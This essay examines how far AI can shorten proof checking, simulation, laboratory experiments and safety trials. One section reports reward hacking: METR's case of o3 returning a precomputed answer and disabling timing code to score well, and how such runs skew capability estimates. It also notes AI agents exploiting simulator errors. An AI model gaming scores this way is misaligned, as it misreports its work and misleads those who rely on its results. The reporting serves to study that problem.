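In a simpler example, they gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The theorem was true, but the successful check was no evidence that the submitted argument was valid.

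Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Someone who needs only the theorem can rely on the Lean version, but because it does not match the written proof, a mathematician who wants to reuse a lemma from the paper has to check that lemma separately.

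They also argue that faithful translation in general is harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program will ever stop, which no algorithm can do for all programs. This seems less worrying in practice because it rules out a method that works for every possible text, but people can still compare a particular theorem with its translation.

### Results that nobody yet understands

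On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. His proof is 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read.

The community that maintains Lean took one day to accept it. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they checked:

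- The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had examined it.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several proof checkers, including some by third parties in other programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

This is about as good as verification gets, and it answers the objections about both meaning and logic. The proof also covers a related family of functions, so it independently confirms the conclusion of OpenAI's earlier result on the zeros. Yet Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge said he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it.

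Formal recognition will take longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The rules date from when reading was the only way to check a proof, but they give people time to learn what a proof contains.

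Heidari and Mohseni (2026) distinguish verified findings from understood ones in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*. They assume for the sake of argument that AI does the core tasks of science better than people. Even then, they say, a society that can use results but not explain them will struggle to notice when something goes wrong and will have no way to check the AI without relying on it.

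Heidari and Mohseni would let society deploy a treatment that has passed its trials without waiting for an explanation of how it works. The treatment would be labelled as verified but not yet understood, and explaining it would become a priority, which they admit would take resources away from finding new treatments. Doctors used general anaesthesia for over a century without fully knowing how it worked, and they still use lithium that way.

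A lack of understanding need not delay the first use of a technology that works. It probably matters more for the next version, because engineers who want to adapt a design to new conditions need to know which features it depends on. If nobody knows, they must either test each change or rely on an AI's explanation. Human review can also delay the release of a result. OpenAI says its model has proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework behind particle physics, but it is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it.

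### Programs that a test can score

Formal proof works for some technology too, chiefly software. CompCert is a compiler, a program that turns source code into machine instructions, with a mathematical proof that its main stages preserve the meaning of the code. In 2011 computer scientists at the University of Utah tested several compilers with random programs. They found errors throughout the ordinary compilers, but in CompCert only in parts that the proof did not cover.

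Few engineers can specify everything they want from a program precisely enough to prove that the program does it, so they usually run it and measure the result. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, relies on this kind of measurement. The user supplies a starting program and a scoring function, which is code that runs a candidate program and returns a number. Language models propose changes to the program, and AlphaEvolve scores each new version and keeps the better ones as starting points for further changes. The loop can repeat thousands of times without human judgement.

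One of AlphaEvolve's results was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best method known before, from 1969, needed 49. Anyone can confirm the new method with algebra. Google also reported that AlphaEvolve had found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in its data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. The rule could go from idea to use quickly because Google could test it on records of past workloads, owned the machines, and needed no new factory or outside approval.

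The method depends on the scoring function measuring what the user wants. A score is usually a stand-in for the real task, and a system that searches for the highest score will sometimes find a way to raise it without doing the task. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, described a case in 2025 in which it had asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast routine for adding up a series of numbers. The model wrote a useless routine that earned an excellent score by finding the answer the scoring program had already worked out, returning it, and disabling the function that made the timing accurate.

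Reward hacking also makes it harder to measure how capable a system is. METR found in June 2026 that its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored runs that involved reward hacking. The model looked much more capable when those runs counted as successes than when they counted as failures.

A proof checker is harder to cheat than a scoring function because its kernel is small and the same for every theorem, and many experts have looked for holes in it. Engineers write a new scoring function for each task, often in a hurry, and a longer search makes the system more likely to find a rare flaw. The usual remedies are to keep some tests hidden, use several different measures and have people read the winning program. These help, but they bring back some of the slow human work.

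### Why a simulation needs measurements

A computer needs a model of the world to evaluate a physical technology. A simulation combines equations with numbers that describe the materials and conditions, then calculates what happens. Engineers almost always have to simplify. For example, they know the equations for airflow very well, but calculating every small eddy around an airliner would take too much computing, so they replace the eddies with approximations adjusted to fit wind-tunnel data.

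Such a model is reliable under conditions where engineers have compared it with measurements, because they know how large its errors are there. Outside those conditions, its approximations may fail, but the program will still produce a neat answer. A model can also lack a mechanism that nobody knows about. For example, a simulated patient cannot suffer a side effect that works through an undiscovered biological pathway, which is one reason drugs are much harder to test by simulation than wings.

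Chaos also limits how far ahead a simulation can usefully forecast, however intelligent the forecaster. In a chaotic system, small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. If an error doubles every two days, measuring the starting conditions twice as accurately extends a useful forecast by two days, and measuring them a thousand times as accurately (about ten doublings) extends it by only 20. The gain would be smaller in the real atmosphere, where the smallest disturbances grow even faster.

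*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI scientists should use simulations as filters, not as replacements for experiments. Researchers can now predict millions of new crystal structures by computer, but a laboratory still has to make the promising ones and measure their properties. The paper adds that AI agents are particularly good at finding unintended exploits, and this applies to simulators as much as to software tests. An agent searching for the best design in an imperfect simulator may pick one that scores well because of the simulator's errors.

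They also consider whether an AI could study existing data, such as health records, instead of running experiments. They conclude that such data can suggest hypotheses and eliminate weak ones but mostly reveals correlations. For example, patients who took a drug may differ from those who did not in ways that nobody recorded. Predicting what will happen under new conditions requires either an experiment or strong assumptions about causes.

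### Weather, aircraft and nuclear weapons

AI has done very well at weather forecasting, where measurements are plentiful. Google DeepMind trained its model GraphCast on about four decades of reconstructed weather data. In 2023 the company reported that GraphCast had beaten the main model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on 90% of the measures it tested, and that it produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute. The European Centre put its own AI model into regular service in February 2025. Forecasters could adopt these systems quickly because they could check every forecast against the actual weather within days and test a new model on past years before relying on it. AI models are still weaker on extremes beyond those in the data. In 2025, Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found that the European Centre's conventional model, which calculates the physics directly, outperformed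 leading AI models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind.

Aircraft makers have less data and more at stake. American rules let a manufacturer show by calculation that an airliner's structure is strong enough, but only if the structure resembles those for which experience has shown the method to be reliable. Otherwise the manufacturer must test it. The Airbus A380 shows why regulators want the test. In 2006 engineers bent a complete wing until it broke, about 3% below the required load, which showed that the calculations were very good but slightly wrong. Airbus then strengthened the wing. The measurements from the test made the model reliable enough for Airbus to show by analysis that the new version complied, without breaking a second wing.

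Maintaining nuclear weapons is the most ambitious attempt to do without full tests. The United States stopped exploding nuclear weapons in 1992, after more than a thousand tests. Its weapons laboratories have since relied on simulations, old test records, inspections of ageing warheads, and experiments on plutonium that stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. Every year the laboratory directors report whether the weapons still work and whether testing needs to resume. They are confident largely because the warheads closely resemble designs that the country exploded in past tests. As parts age or are replaced, the warheads gradually become less like those designs.

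Simulations can be wrong when they go beyond the data, as one of the same laboratories found. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California built a giant laser to make a pellet of hydrogen fuel ignite by nuclear fusion. Simulations had indicated that it would succeed, but a campaign to reach ignition ended in 2012 well short of the goal. The laboratory succeeded in December 2022, after another decade of experiments and corrected models. Its scientists had some of the world's best computers and knew the basic physics, but they lacked measurements of fuel under the conditions the laser would create, and they could get those only by firing it.

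Better AI could make all these models faster and more accurate, and it could choose the few experiments that would improve them most. But there is usually little data to check a model of a hypothetical technology against, just as there was little for the fusion laser before 2012.

### Designs for machines that nobody can build yet

Eric Drexler has proposed a way to reason about technologies that nobody yet has the tools to build, which he calls *exploratory engineering*. It aims to show on paper that some version of a machine is physically possible. The engineer uses only well-established physics and chooses a design because it is easy to analyse, even if others would perform better. Wherever a quantity is uncertain, the engineer assumes an unfavourable value and leaves a wide margin. If the design still works under these assumptions, a better one probably exists.

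Spaceflight is a good precedent. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the equation for a rocket's final speed and showed that liquid fuel could in principle carry a rocket into space. He was right, and the first satellite flew 54 years later. Nobody could have predicted that date from his calculation, and engineers still had to develop the pumps, alloys and guidance systems.

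Drexler applied the method to molecular manufacturing in his book *Nanosystems* (1992). He proposed machines a few billionths of a metre across that would hold reactive molecules and bring them together at precise positions. The molecules would bond into components, which larger machines would assemble into products. He calculated the forces, the vibration caused by heat and the resulting error rates, and concluded that such machines could work.

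The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a football-shaped carbon molecule, disagreed and raised two objections in *Scientific American* in 2001. A machine that controlled every atom in a reaction would need many tiny fingers, and there is no room for them at that scale (the "fat fingers" problem). The atoms would also stick to the fingers (the "sticky fingers" problem).

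Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole reactive molecules and leave the rest to ordinary chemistry, much as a ribosome joins components one by one to build a protein in a living cell. The two men continued the argument in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003. Smalley answered that enzymes and ribosomes work in water, where many of the products Drexler wanted, such as silicon and steel, could not be made. Without water, he argued, pushing two molecules together would seldom produce the intended reaction. Drexler maintained that accurate positioning could guide reactions in place of an enzyme.

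Smalley's first objection was largely aimed at a machine that Drexler had not designed. His later objection is better because it concerns which reactions would work, a question that theory alone had not settled. Some evidence supports Drexler. In 2003, researchers at Osaka University used a microscope tip to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put another in its place, which showed that mechanical force can make and break chosen bonds. But doing this to one atom on a carefully prepared crystal is still very far from manufacturing.

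The 2006 American review that Drexler cites in support was more guarded than his summary of it. Its committee wrote that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency that a molecular manufacturing system would eventually achieve. Those factors would determine whether the technology was useful.

Drexler now argues that AI has removed the main obstacle. In 1981 he suggested protein design as the first step, because proteins are molecular machines that living cells already make, but designing new ones turned out to be extremely difficult. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* he writes that AlphaFold and later AI systems for designing proteins have opened the path after 40 years of disappointing progress. He also says that a long chain of developments still lies ahead, from engineering systems of proteins through several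 further generations of materials and devices. He expects design to be the bottleneck again, and AI to determine the pace of progress.

Researchers now routinely design proteins that do not exist in nature, so the claim about proteins is well founded. What comes next is much less certain, because each generation of devices would have to build the next, and at each one somebody must make the parts, measure them and find out why some fail. Drexler notes that existing software can easily model the moving machinery, but the standard versions treat chemical bonds as fixed. Predicting how bonds form takes slower quantum calculations, which also need checking against experiments.

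A sound exploratory analysis can show that known physics allows a machine, which helps people decide which research to fund. An AI could produce many such analyses and catch many of the mistakes in them. But such an analysis does not show how to build the machine, what it would cost, how often it would fail or how it would affect health.

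## How far can AI shorten physical experiments and safety tests?

Scientists and engineers run physical tests mainly to find out what works, such as which molecule blocks a protein, and to show how rarely the finished product fails. AI can greatly shorten the search for what works by helping researchers choose better experiments, so that they need fewer. It helps less with failure rates, because showing that an accident is rare usually takes a very large number of trials, no matter who runs them.

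### The number of cycles and the length of each

A search usually goes in cycles. A chemist designs some molecules, makes them, tests them and uses the results to design the next batch. Roughly,

Time to find a good design = number of cycles × length of one cycle

The Danish drug company Novo Nordisk told Reuters in November 2026 that AI had cut the number of cycles from around eight to three and the length of each from eight weeks to four, according to CNA's *Big Pharma, with eye on Anthropic, says AI is shrinking drug discovery*. Together, these changes would cut the total from about 64 weeks to 12, making the process about five times faster. Fewer cycles alone would have cut it to 24 weeks, and shorter cycles alone to about 32. The two gains multiply, so a moderate improvement in each produces a large one overall.

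These are rounded figures from a company describing its own work. Other drug makers reported or expected smaller gains over a longer stretch of research. Novartis said its average time from project start to drug candidate had fallen from three years to between 18 months and two years, which is 1.5 to 2 times faster. A Sanofi executive expected AI to cut early discovery by 20% to 25% within two years and perhaps by half within five. The claims are compatible because a project also includes work outside the cycles, such as choosing the target. The 52 weeks that Novo Nordisk's figures imply are only about 7% of the 13.5 years that a typical successful drug takes.

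Planning alone cannot make an experimental cycle shorter than its physical steps, though some of those steps can be shortened more than it seems. Hebenstreit and colleagues mention an automated materials laboratory that sintered its samples (heated a powder until the grains fused) in 10 minutes instead of the usual two to six hours. Experiments on living cells are harder to shorten because cells have a maximum growth rate.

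### How software chooses the next experiment

Scientists learn most from an experiment when they can't already predict its result and the possible results would lead to different conclusions. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain bacterium. Testing them one at a time takes about 500 tests on average. A chemist could instead number the compounds in binary and prepare ten mixtures, one for each digit, with a compound going into the third mixture, for example, if the third digit of its number is 1. The mixtures that kill the bacterium show which digits of the active compound's number are 1, so the ten results identify it. This takes a fiftieth of the tests and only one incubation cycle, since all ten mixtures can be incubated together. The method works only if the compounds don't interfere with one another, and real searches are seldom this simple.

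For messier problems, such as finding the best ingredients and temperature for a catalyst, the usual method is Bayesian optimisation. The software fits a statistical model to the results so far. For each experiment it could run next, the model gives a predicted result and a measure of how uncertain that prediction is. The software picks an experiment that looks promising, or one in a region it knows little about, and then updates the model with the result. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) writes this as choosing the experiment *a* with the highest value of

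U(a) + η I(a) − λ Cost(a) − κ Risk(a)

U is how useful the result is expected to be in itself, and I is how much it is expected to reveal about the system. The weights η, λ and κ (eta, lambda and kappa) set how much the laboratory cares about learning, cost and danger. If η is too low, the software may keep refining the first decent recipe it finds and miss a much better one.

A self-driving laboratory connects software of this kind to robots that carry out the experiments. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how much the software reduces the number of experiments needed. To reach a given performance, a reference method needed a median of 6 times as many experiments as the software, and this ratio tended to be higher when there were more variables to set. A laboratory that picks recipes at random needs 69 tries for an even chance of finding one in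 the best 1%. A sixfold reduction would cut that to about 12.

Most of these comparisons are against random choice, which a competent chemist would probably beat. Many of the searches also used tables of old results instead of new experiments. One found a 20-fold saving among 2,121 catalyst compositions. Comparisons that test both methods in real experiments are rarer and more informative. In one, researchers making films for solar cells tried 85 sets of conditions, and Bayesian optimisation found four times as many high-performing films as a method that spread its trials evenly. Only about 40% of the 111 papers that Adesiji and colleagues examined reported any benchmark, and researchers may be more likely to publish comparisons in which their system does better.

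The ratio also compares the number of experiments, not the time they take. A laboratory with 69 furnaces could test all 69 random recipes in a day, while software that chooses one recipe a day would need 12 days for its 12 experiments. Many systems compromise by choosing a batch of experiments for each cycle.

Bayesian optimisation has weaknesses that a more knowledgeable AI might remedy. *Data-driven optimization* (2026) points out that self-driving laboratories rely on it almost exclusively, although it struggles when the budget is small and there are dozens of settings to choose. A person who has read the literature would rule out most combinations immediately. Hur and Lee (2026), in *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck*, propose having a language model do this and a statistical model rank the remaining combinations. They would also replace slow measurements with quick ones where those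 are good enough. For instance, pressing a point into a metal to measure its hardness gives a fair estimate of its strength under tension, except when hidden pores cause it to break. They have not yet published results for the complete system.

Hur and Lee also describe a 2025 study in which Gupta, Hartford and Liu shuffled experimental results before showing them to several language-model agents. The agents' choices did not change, so they were apparently relying on what they had learned in training and ignoring the experiments. Newer models may be better at using results. In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026), a robot mixed dyes to match a target colour, and a language model needed fewer rounds than Bayesian optimisation did. But the way dyes combine is well known, so a model with plenty of background knowledge would be expected to do well. The result is weak evidence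 of how language models would perform on chemistry that nobody has written down.

### Self-driving laboratories in practice

The best-known example is the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which makes inorganic powders. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the lab made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. The targets came from databases of compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable. For each target, models trained on published syntheses suggested up to five recipes and a temperature for heating the ingredients. Robot arms mixed the ingredients, heated them in a furnace, ground up the product and measured how it scattered X-rays, which indicates how its atoms are arranged. Other models estimated from the X-ray pattern how much of the target the product contained. If no recipe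 yielded more than 50%, an algorithm proposed new ones based on calculated energies and the intermediate compounds that had formed in earlier experiments.

The A-Lab tested 355 recipes, about 21 a day, and 37% of them produced their target. Recipes modelled on the literature accounted for 35 of the 41 targets it made, and learning from failed recipes added only six. But by recording which pairs of substances react, the A-Lab could rule out up to 80% of the possible recipes for some targets without trying them.

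Robert Palgrave of University College London and Leslie Schoop of Princeton University analysed the data and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Chemistry World (2024) reports their two main objections. They argued that about two thirds of the targets were ordered versions of known compounds in which different elements share the same positions at random. Palgrave also said that the automated reading of the X-ray patterns was "completely novice human level" and had misidentified some of the products. Leeman, Liu and colleagues later published a peer-reviewed version of the critique, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*. Gerbrand Ceder, one of the leaders of the A-Lab, agreed that a human could analyse the samples better but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

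Szymanski and colleagues later published an *Author Correction*. After reanalysing the patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of the successes and found four inconclusive. They dropped another compound because the training data had included it by mistake. That leaves 36 successes from 57 targets, or 63%. They also explained that by "novel" they had meant new to the A-Lab's software, not necessarily new to science, which concedes much of the criticism. The argument about what the A-Lab had made lasted far longer than the 17 days of experiments. The A-Lab is good evidence that robots can make many different powders with little help, but weak evidence that they can discover materials quickly.

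Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* that laboratories should report separately how many experiments they attempted, how many were valid and how many claims an independent test confirmed. Many headline speed-ups are based only on the number of attempts.

An impressive recent project in biology comes from OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, an American company that runs automated laboratories. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how OpenAI's GPT-5 model designed mixtures for making proteins outside living cells. Ginkgo's robots combined the ingredients in plates with 384 tiny wells, incubated them for about 20 hours and measured how much of a test protein had formed. GPT-5 then analysed the results and designed the next round. The project tested 29,527 different mixtures over six rounds.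 The best one made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the lowest published cost of $698.

The six rounds took six months. Incubation would have taken only five days if all the plates in each round had gone into the incubator together, so biology did not limit the pace. Much of the work people did between rounds was routine laboratory work, such as changing stock solutions that the robots could not dispense accurately and buying ingredients that GPT-5 had specified. They also improved the cell extract and the DNA template, and before the fourth round they gave the model internet access and the paper that reported the existing record. These changes make it hard to tell how much of the 40% was due to GPT-5. Nobody ran the same robots with a human expert or Bayesian optimisation for comparison, and the $698 comes from the earlier paper, not from a new test in the same laboratory. OpenAI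 emphasises that the model set the new record within three rounds of getting internet access and the paper.

The work could clearly go faster. A team that could keep the machines supplied and run one round every two days would finish six rounds in less than two weeks. Teams can also test more samples in each round by running tests in parallel. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) reports that the chemist Edward Sargent's group, which works on catalysts that turn carbon dioxide into useful chemicals, tested 30 catalysts in two hours and let chemists correct the software's model directly when it conflicted with what they knew. Another obstacle is that few researchers own such equipment. Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh is addressing that with a shared 60,000-square-foot automated laboratory that has more than 80 major instruments.

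### Whether a superhuman AI would need many experiments

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that a superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, expect experiments to slow such an AI much less than people assume. They set out their reasons in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that an AI would sometimes have to wait for results, but they argue that thinking can substitute for experiments, and they list several ways:

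- An AI could notice that old observations already contain the answer.
- It could find a quicker test that is just as reliable, or run many quick and unreliable tests side by side.
- It could combine many tests in one experiment and do the hard work of untangling the results.
- It could build a tool that runs experiments faster, such as a single bacterium engineered to make every drug it wants to try.
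- It could build a device that works whichever of its best guesses is true, and skip the test.

People already do all of this to some extent. The ten mixtures that identify one compound among 1,000 are an example of combining tests. Yudkowsky and Soares also compare programmers, who try things constantly because each attempt takes little effort, with space probe engineers, who plan for years because they get only one attempt. People evidently think harder when experiments are harder to run, and a better thinker could take that further.

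Their example of removing a bottleneck is the Human Genome Project, which took 13 years instead of the planned 15 because researchers kept improving their methods. That is only about 1.15 times faster. The longer history supports them better, because the improvements continued after the project ended and a laboratory can now read a human genome in about a day. Tomašev and colleagues also cite sequencing as an example of the cost of physical testing falling by several orders of magnitude. That drop took many years of building and refining instruments, though, and nobody knows how much of that time a cleverer designer could have saved.

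Yudkowsky and Soares use Einstein as their example of learning from old data. In 1915 his general theory of relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about since 1859. Yudkowsky and Soares say that careful thinkers could see the theory was right long before the eclipse of 1919, when astronomers measured how much the Sun bends starlight. They put the wait for that test at eight years, which makes sense only if it began in 1911, when Einstein first predicted a measurable bending of starlight during an eclipse. His 1911 figure was half the correct one. He found the right value in 1915 by improving the theory, without any new measurement. Reasoning took the place of an experiment in this case, but anyone who had trusted the best available reasoning in 1911 would have expected only half the actual bending.

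Particle physics is a hard case for the argument. Physicists proposed the Higgs boson, a particle linked to the origin of mass, in 1964 and found it in 2012. In between they had to build the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, which the European laboratory CERN approved in 1994 and switched on in 2008. Bayes' rule shows why more thought about the existing data would not have been enough. For two theories A and B,

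new odds of A against B = old odds × (probability of the data if A is true ÷ probability of the data if B is true)

If both theories predict every measurement so far, the fraction is 1 and the data don't change the odds. A physicist can still prefer the simpler theory, but that is risky. Many theorists had good reasons to expect the collider to find a family of new particles predicted by a theory called supersymmetry, but so far it has found none of them.

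Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a superhuman physicist would find another test. For relativity, they suggest observing black holes or comparing clocks on satellites, which would take a society with spaceflight less than a day. In 1915, however, the first satellite was still 42 years away. A cheaper kind of accelerator may well be possible, but someone would have to build it.

The missing data is easier to get for most proposed technologies than for particle physics. Battery and vaccine developers, for example, can get it in weeks or months with existing equipment. For those technologies, Yudkowsky and Soares are probably right that much greater intelligence would remove many of the cycles, and Novo Nordisk's fall from eight to three may be a mild example.

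Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is about what an AI could work out for itself. They call the demand for new observations a "crutch" for a civilisation prone to hindsight bias and cheating. A regulator or buyer who cannot check the AI's reasoning cannot rule out these problems, so they have good reason to insist on a test. The most important fact about a new product is often how rarely it harms anyone, which is hard to deduce from old data.

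### How many trials show that a failure is rare

Suppose that a machine fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and that the uses are independent. The probability of no failures in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a perfect record leaves plausible, set this to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

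p ≈ 3/n

Using the rule of three, statisticians can say with 95% confidence after n trials without a failure that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. A thousand trials without a failure support a rate below about 3 in 1,000, and supporting a rate below one in a million takes about three million failure-free trials.

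This formula has no term for intelligence. An AI can run the trials faster or more cheaply, but it needs just as many unless it uses another kind of evidence.

### Driverless cars

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. Crashes on American roads were killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports their finding that a driverless car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than a human driver. The rule of three gives the same figure, since 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 is about 275 million.

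If the cars drive day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, 100 of them cover 60,000 miles a day and 10,000 cover six million. The table also uses the 2015 injury rate for human drivers, 78 per 100 million miles, from testimony by RAND.

| What the test must show | Miles needed | 100 cars | 10,000 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more injuries than human drivers (if none occur) | 3.8 million | 64 days | 15 hours |
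| No more deaths than human drivers (if none occur) | 275 million | 12.5 years | 46 days |
| The rate of deaths to within 20%, if it is close to the human rate | 8.8 billion | 400 years | 4 years |

The figure in the last row is larger because a precise estimate requires enough deaths to count, about 96 here. Kalra and Paddock concluded that existing fleets would need tens or hundreds of years to drive the required distances, and that test-driving alone could not show a car's safety before its release. Fortune (2016) quotes Paddock as saying that no developer had yet logged more than about 1.3 million miles, and that even 10 million would not support statistical conclusions about safety.

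A larger fleet solves much of this problem, because 10,000 cars can drive at the same time. But a company that puts 10,000 cars on public roads has already deployed them, and other road users share the risk of the test.

A car twice as safe as a human driver could also fail the test, since it would still have about a 78% chance of being involved in at least one death within 275 million miles. The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same, but developers change the software often. Strictly speaking, miles driven by an old version are not evidence about a new one. In practice, engineers count those miles as a matter of judgement, not statistics, because most of the program has not changed.

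Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has since driven far more than any fleet of 2016. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a study of its first 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, its cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or worse and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. By the end of September 2025 the total had reached 127 million miles, and the company still reported about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries. An earlier study with the insurer Swiss Re used liability claims instead of crash reports and found 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo took part in all of this research, but the results agree across different kinds of data and the differences are very large.

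There is much less evidence on deaths. At the human rate, 127 million miles would produce about 1.4 deaths. At least two people had died by then in crashes involving a Waymo car, and in both cases another vehicle had run into it. With two deaths, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 6.3, so the figures rule out only a rate above about 5 per 100 million miles, more than four times the human average. Lowering that limit to the human rate would take about 580 million miles in total, with no further deaths. Excluding crashes the Waymo car did not cause would lower its rate but make the comparison unequal, because the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles includes all deaths, whoever was at fault. The fleet has grown since, so a firmer answer may come soon.

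Even so, Waymo's cars are probably less deadly than human drivers, because what prevents serious injuries should also prevent many deaths. Using serious injuries, which are more common, to judge the risk of death saves a great deal of time. But the inference fails if the cars fail in some unusual way that rarely hurts people but is fatal when it does.

### Testing the dangerous cases first

Most test miles give safety engineers very little information because nothing dangerous happens in them. In 2023 Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan trained AI to drive the simulated traffic around a test car and to create dangerous situations far more often than real traffic does. To estimate the normal crash rate, they then gave each crash less weight the rarer its circumstances are on real roads. They reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. At that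 rate, 275 million miles of testing would shrink to between 2,750 and 275,000 miles.

This is probably the best evidence that AI can shorten a safety test rather than just run it on more machines. The method works because the researchers add information about how often each dangerous situation occurs. The estimate is only as accurate as that information, and it gives no weight to situations that nobody has included. Companies would still need to drive ordinary miles to discover those situations, but perhaps far fewer.

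Aviation has long had to manage without direct tests of its rarest failures. Regulators want a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. To show that by flying, a manufacturer would need three billion hours without one, which would take a thousand aircraft flying continuously more than 300 years. Engineers instead test each part, install backups and multiply the probabilities of failure. If two independent computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. This calculation only holds if the failures are independent, and two computers with the same programming error will fail together. AI could search for such shared causes faster and more thoroughly than people do, though a regulator would want some assurance that it had not missed one.

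### Harm that takes ten years to appear

Testing in parallel increases the number of trials but not the length of each one. A thousand people who take a drug for ten years and 10,000 people who take it for one year both provide 10,000 person-years of data, and the two studies are about equally informative if the risk is the same every year. But the one-year study cannot detect a harm that begins only in the tenth year, even with ten million participants.

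Some harms are rare and take decades to appear. From the 1940s, doctors gave pregnant women a synthetic hormone called diethylstilbestrol, or DES, to prevent miscarriages. In 1971 Arthur Herbst and colleagues in Boston linked DES to a rare vaginal cancer in the patients' daughters, then in their teens and early twenties. The cancer affects about one exposed daughter in 1,000. By the rule of three, a study would have needed to follow around 3,000 exposed daughters for about 20 years to have a good chance of seeing a case. Asbestos causes a cancer of the lining of the lungs that usually takes 20 to 50 years to appear.

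Materials also fail slowly, but engineers can partly avoid the wait by heating them. Many chemical reactions roughly double in speed for every 10°C rise in temperature, so a plastic kept 40°C above its normal temperature may age 16 times faster and go through ten years of wear in seven and a half months. This works if heat only speeds up the process that would have happened anyway. The results will be misleading if heat starts a different process, such as melting, or if sunlight is what normally causes the failure. An AI that understood the chemistry better could choose the right test conditions more often, but someone would still have to compare its predictions with parts that had aged normally.

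Engineers can heat many materials to age them faster, but researchers have no equivalent way to speed up a side effect in a patient. They can use animals that live for only two or three years, or look for early signs of damage, but both methods depend on knowing how those results relate to later disease in people. AI might improve that knowledge considerably. A system that had studied many hormones might have flagged diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic estrogen once prescribed to pregnant women, as a risk to the fetus. One that read every hospital's records might have noticed the cancers in these women's daughters before the physician Arthur Herbst did, but it would have had no cases to notice until the daughters were old enough to develop the disease.

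## Would clinical trials become much faster?

Trials in people take 9.2 of the 13.5 years that a typical successful drug needs, so AI can't shorten the total by much unless it shortens the trials. Amodei thinks it could. He accepts that bureaucracy causes some of the delay but attributes much of it to the drugs themselves. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, and drugs for Alzheimer's disease are similar. A company needs a huge study to show that such a drug does more good than harm, and the regulator then faces a difficult decision. A drug with a large, obvious benefit would need fewer patients and an easier review. Amodei thinks that if AI produced many drugs like that, each might take about a year from start to finish, and a disease might need only a few tries.

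### Why a larger effect needs fewer patients

The statistics behind this argument are sound. A typical trial compares the average result in two groups, one taking the new drug and one taking a placebo or an older treatment. Patients vary, so the averages would differ a little even if the drug did nothing. Suppose that results vary between patients with a standard deviation of σ (sigma), and that the drug improves the average by δ (delta). With n patients in each group, the uncertainty in the difference between the averages is

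standard error = σ × √(2/n)

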